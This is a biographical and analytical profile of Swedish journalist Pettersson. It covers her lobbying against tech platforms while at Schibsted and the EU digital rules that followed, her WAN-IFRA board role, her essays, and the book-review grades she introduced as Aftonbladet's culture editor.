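Pettersson's views were convenient for her employer. Schibsted has called Google and Facebook direct competitors for advertising revenue, and almost everything she asked for would have helped it compete, including higher taxes on the platforms, stricter competition policy and limits on their use of data. Jeff Jarvis, an American journalism professor, makes the same charge against the news media in general. According to a review in Democracy Journal, he argues that publications spread frightening claims about technology companies because those companies took their advertisers.

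An open letter from the spring of 2019 fits this explanation rather well. The publishers of Aftonbladet and its sister paper Svenska Dagbladet signed the letter, which compared Apple to a "whimsical feudal lord", according to Digiday's *Schibsted becomes latest publisher to back Spotify's feud with Apple*. Apple earned little from advertising and had a better reputation for privacy than Google or Facebook. But it took 15 to 30 percent of the price of subscriptions sold through its app store and kept the customers' data. Schibsted, which was by then relying more on subscriptions, presented Apple as a threat to free journalism on a par with Facebook and Google.

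Pettersson was open about the conflict in the interview, where she called the platforms competitors throughout, and IPS Journal's author note listed her post at Schibsted. In the preface to the Swedish edition of the book, *Internet är trasigt* (Gelin and Pettersson, 2018), she wrote about Harvard, seven years of hatred and threats as political editor, and how much better she slept after leaving Aftonbladet. She did not mention that she now worked for a competitor of the companies she was criticising. That detail belonged in the preface, where she explained why she had written the book, even though authors often leave such details to the jacket.

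The best defence of her sincerity is that she held these views before Schibsted employed her, as her Harvard year and her column about Facebook's "rage machine" show. Schibsted seems to have hired her because she already agreed with it. The book also rests partly on evidence that has little to do with Scandinavian advertising. One of its main witnesses is Maria Ressa, the founder of the Philippine news site Rappler, who said she was fighting both President Duterte's propaganda and Facebook's failure to stop it. Schibsted's earnings have no bearing on whether Facebook helped to spread threats against Ressa's reporters.

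Self-interest better explains what Pettersson left out. Wang asked her how the GDPR was affecting media companies that collect user data themselves, but she answered only about Google and Facebook. Four months later, Skogen Lund announced that Schibsted would use its ability to collect and process data to develop its advertising. According to Nieman Lab, online classified sites had at one point brought in roughly 40 percent of the group's revenue. Such sites, like the platforms, benefit from already being large.

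At a media conference in Bergen in 2023, someone pointed out to Pettersson's successor, Petra Wikström, that Schibsted also collected a lot of data. Wikström replied that the group gathered data only on its own services and told users how, while Google also gathered it from other companies' sites (Schibsted, 2023). This difference is real, but it is one of scale and reach. The privacy group noyb has since criticised Schibsted for making visitors to Aftonbladet and its other Swedish sites choose between paying and being tracked for advertising. Pettersson's argument that people deserve a share of what their data earn would apply to those visitors too, and it is the only idea from these years that could have cost her employer money.

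### What became of the rules

In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld nearly all of the ruling against Google and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Schibsted fared less well on tax, because the Commission shelved its planned digital levy in July 2021 to make room for an international agreement. Pettersson had expected the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed law on tracking and electronic communications, to matter even more than the GDPR, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

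The EU did pass other laws that followed her line of argument. Schibsted worked hardest on the Digital Markets Act, asking for limits on the data large platforms could collect and more openness about how they sell advertising. *En modererad mediemarknad* (Lundqvist, 2024), published by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, a government agency, describes the new EU rules as a way to make competition between platforms and news media fairer.

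Publishers' main demand for the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content, was that platforms be barred from removing or restricting anything a news organisation had published. They did not get it. *News media lobbying and the EU's Digital Services Act* (Olsen, Figenschou and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 media leaders and lobbyists about the campaign. Schibsted had published a paper on the coming law in 2019, when Pettersson ran its policy work, and its policy staff later advised the Norwegian media. The publishers' opponents included platforms, fact-checkers and civil society groups, who called the exemption a privilege for one industry and warned that it would protect outlets such as Russia Today.

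Pettersson's book contains a good argument for the opponents' side. If propaganda sites can pass for newspapers, a law that protects newspapers has to define them, and nobody found a definition that worked across Europe. The charge of self-interest also did practical damage, because it helped the platforms present themselves as defenders of the public. The lobbyists told Olsen and colleagues that the platforms had paid some of the groups that supported them. But the researchers warned that their interviewees probably played down their own commercial motives, and the same caution applies to Pettersson's interview. Publishers later won a weaker protection in the European Media Freedom Act, which requires platforms to discuss removals with media companies that consider them unfair.

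Pettersson had left long before then. A note under her *Journalism in the age of rage*, dated 5 December 2019, says she was director of public policy "until recently". Schibsted's *Public Policy* page confirms that Wikström has led the team since 1 January 2020.

### Chair of the Media Freedom Board

Early in her time at Schibsted, Pettersson became chair of WAN-IFRA's Media Freedom Board. The association's executive committee confirmed her election in London on 9 March 2018. She succeeded Lars Munch, chairman of the Danish newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus, who had held the post since 2013.

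The board advises WAN-IFRA on its programmes for news organisations in countries where the press is under pressure. When Pettersson took over, the programmes supported about 150 media organisations and more than 600 people in 25 countries with training, mentoring and help running a business. Her main task was to advise on a five-year plan and help the programmes expand. Much of the money comes from governments. Sweden's aid agency, Sida, gave more than €12 million over about a decade, according to WAN-IFRA. Board members also help find new donors.

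The post suited her interest in threats to journalists but stayed close to Schibsted's concerns. WAN-IFRA represents publishers and treats their economic independence as a condition of press freedom, with good reason, since a newspaper that cannot pay its staff is easy to pressure or buy. This also means that campaigning for press freedom can look much like campaigning for publishers' income.

Pettersson stayed on WAN-IFRA's Supervisory Board for some months after becoming culture editor. World of Print's *New Board Leaders Take Office at WAN-IFRAs Annual Meeting* (2020) lists her among the members who left around the general assembly of 16 September 2020. She probably left the Media Freedom Board at the same time, and certainly by May 2021, when the Swedish publisher Victoria Svanberg was its new chair.

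## Culture editor of Aftonbladet since 2020

Åsa Linderborg stepped down as Aftonbladet's culture editor in July 2019, after ten years in the post, and stayed at the paper as a senior reporter. She came from further left than Pettersson. Her mother had sat in parliament for the Left Party, and Linderborg had worked for its youth wing when it still called itself communist. She was also a historian, whose doctoral thesis examined how the Social Democrats had used the writing of history to strengthen their own power. (Her successor had been the party's communications director.)

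Linderborg had only just taken over in 2009 when the culture pages ran an article alleging that Israel had harvested organs from Palestinians, setting off a diplomatic row between Israel and Sweden. The most damaging dispute came in 2017, during the #MeToo movement, when Aftonbladet published accusations of misconduct against Benny Fredriksson, the director of Stockholm City Theatre. Linderborg was responsible for their publication. Fredriksson resigned and took his own life three months later. In March 2019 the Press Opinion Council, then the Swedish press's own ethics tribunal, censured the paper for its coverage. Linderborg later said that during that time she had become like everyone else and got carried along.

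The council censured the paper again that December, after Linderborg had left the post. It found that a column in the culture section had caused unjustified harm to Martin Kragh, a scholar of Russia, by alleging that he had cooperated with British intelligence.

News of that ruling came out on 2 December 2019, and three days later Journalisten reported that Pettersson would be the new culture editor. She took over in 2020. It is unclear whether she got a fixed term or any particular instructions. LO has the right to appoint only the political editor, so the publisher presumably chose her.

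Pettersson wanted the culture page to be a clearer place for debate about the great existential questions of the time. Both censures were for what the paper had printed about a named person. Essays on large questions are less likely to ruin someone's reputation than accusations against a theatre director, though that may not be why she preferred them.

In the book she had published with Martin Gelin a year earlier, Pettersson argued that the press restrains itself through its code of ethics. The council had censured the journalism of the section she was now taking over twice within nine months, which was awkward for that argument. The argument still holds, because Aftonbladet had at least submitted to a tribunal that could rule against it. But the council ruled on the Fredriksson coverage about a year after his death, so the code gives people in his position very little protection when they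 need it.

### Essays on the pandemic, race and history

Pettersson kept writing for Social Europe after she became culture editor. Her 2019 columns were mostly about technology companies, while her later essays are about wider social questions.

Two of them deal with the coronavirus. In one, Pettersson argued that the pandemic had exposed the weaknesses of a short-sighted and "hyper-individualistic" social system. In the other, she called the crisis a social challenge that was hitting the poor hardest, and said that people who used to feel secure were now being reminded of this.

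Pettersson's claim about the poor has held up well. In Sweden, as in many other countries, people with low incomes died of COVID-19 at higher rates than people with high incomes. Many poorer people had jobs they could not do from home, and they more often lived in crowded housing. Her criticism is less convincing as an explanation of why some countries suffered more than others, because it is harder to show that individualism was to blame. Sweden, Norway and Finland have broadly similar welfare states, yet Sweden had far more deaths per capita in 2020 than either of the others. Decisions about restrictions and the state of care homes evidently mattered too.

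She also wrote about racism in the United States, which she saw as a deep division tearing the country apart. In another essay, she argued that struggles over race and gender are fundamentally about being included in the political community as equals.

If Pettersson is right, the people on the left who have long complained that campaigns about race and gender distract from class are drawing a false contrast, because the labour movement also began by demanding inclusion. Swedish workers campaigned for the vote as well as for higher wages.

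Her description fits struggles for voting rights or equal treatment by the police well, because people there are asking for something others already have. It fits less well when a group wants recognition of its differences or reserved places in an institution, because people who agree on equal membership can still disagree about those. Equal standing also doesn't determine how much money anyone should have, so the argument can reconcile the two camps on the left without settling what they should do first.

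In another essay, Pettersson discussed the idea that history "ended" in 1989. It came from the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who suggested that year that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, in the sense that no rival system would prove better. Pettersson replied that history had returned "with a vengeance" because of deregulation that the people announcing its end had supported.

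This extends her Harvard essay on the lost balance between labour and capital, since deregulation removed some of the remaining limits on capital. There is a reasonable case that deregulation contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and that the crisis and the austerity after it considerably reduced trust in established parties.

But deregulation cannot explain everything that has gone wrong for liberal democracy since 1989. China's Communist Party never gave up power, and Russia's return to authoritarian rule had causes of its own, including the war in Chechnya. If Pettersson mainly had the European far right in mind, her essay is also in tension with her September 2019 column, which relied on Cas Mudde's view that supply from parties matters more than demand from voters. The two explanations are compatible if economic insecurity makes voters receptive and parties turn that into votes,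 but then deregulation is one cause among several.

*Can we change the climate on climate change?* is the essay closest to her stated aim for the culture page. In it, she was impressed by a fictional account of the threat to humanity. A novel can make a slow and scattered danger feel like something that happens to particular people, which a scientific report rarely does. It may not change what readers do, however, since people who pick up a novel about climate change are often already worried.

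### Grades for book reviews

Pettersson's best-documented change as culture editor, though a small one, was to start giving numerical grades to the books Aftonbladet reviewed, in 2024. Swedish papers had long graded films this way, but Aftonbladet was the first to grade books, and the decision drew criticism.

The usual objection to grades is that they replace an argument with a number. A reader who sees a three may not find out why the critic gave it, and the same three can mean a competent thriller or an ambitious poetry collection that half fails. Critics may also favor the middle of the scale, because they know that publishers will use a top mark in advertisements and that a very low one will start a fight.

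On the other hand, a grade forces critics to commit to a judgment. Readers can finish a long review, full of plot and comparisons, without learning whether the book is any good. Most people also have time for only a few of the books published each year, and grades help them choose which books and reviews to read.

Pettersson defended the change in Journalisten in November 2026, mainly by citing its effect on readers. She said that some time after the change, the paper had seen more engagement with its criticism and had reached more young people. She had no recent figures but felt very sure that the effect had lasted. She also said that the paper had to guide readers clearly because it was competing with powerful algorithms, and that it was illogical to give grades in film reviews but not in other criticism.

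The figures are not detailed enough to settle much. "Engagement" could mean that more people opened the reviews, that they read further, or that they argued about the grades. A novelty that the literary world is complaining about will also attract readers for a while. Aftonbladet could test this fairly easily by showing the grade to some visitors and hiding it from others, then comparing how much of the review each group read. If people who saw the grade read less, the critics of grading would have a point even if the number of visitors had risen.

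Engagement is also an odd measure for Pettersson to rely on, given her earlier complaint that Facebook judges posts by how strongly people react to them. An important difference is that a critic who has read the book decides the grade, whereas Facebook's ranking depends on what users click. The danger would come if editors later began choosing books because they were likely to get a one or a five.

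Her point about films is the weakest part of the defence. It shows that a paper should treat films and books alike unless they differ in a relevant way, but a paper could do that by dropping the grades for films. They may also differ, because cinema audiences choose among a handful of new films each week, so a simple ranking is useful. Readers choose among thousands of old and new books, and often want to know what kind of book it is before they ask how good it is.

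Other editors have nevertheless come to favour grades. Seven newspapers in the regional group Gota Media introduced them for book reviews in 2025. That December, Alba Mogensen, culture editor of the regional paper Ystads Allehanda, named Aftonbladet's grades *årets flipp*, which probably means the hit of the year, as opposed to the flop. In November 2026 Kulturnytt, Swedish Radio's culture news programme, announced numerical grades for reviews of every art form, going further than Aftonbladet's book grades.

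The radio's decision is the more interesting endorsement of grades, because a public broadcaster does not need clicks to sell advertising or subscriptions. But it does need listeners, and the decision shows that its editors expect grades to be useful, not that grades have improved criticism.

Pettersson responded to the news on Bluesky, writing that she looked forward to a debate about "betrayal, decay & cultural twilight". When Journalisten asked whether she had been right all along, she said yes. She was not surprised by the radio's decision and expected more media to follow.

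Her remark about algorithms concerned competition for readers. No signed column giving her views on AI or Silicon Valley's billionaires has been found, though she may well have written some.
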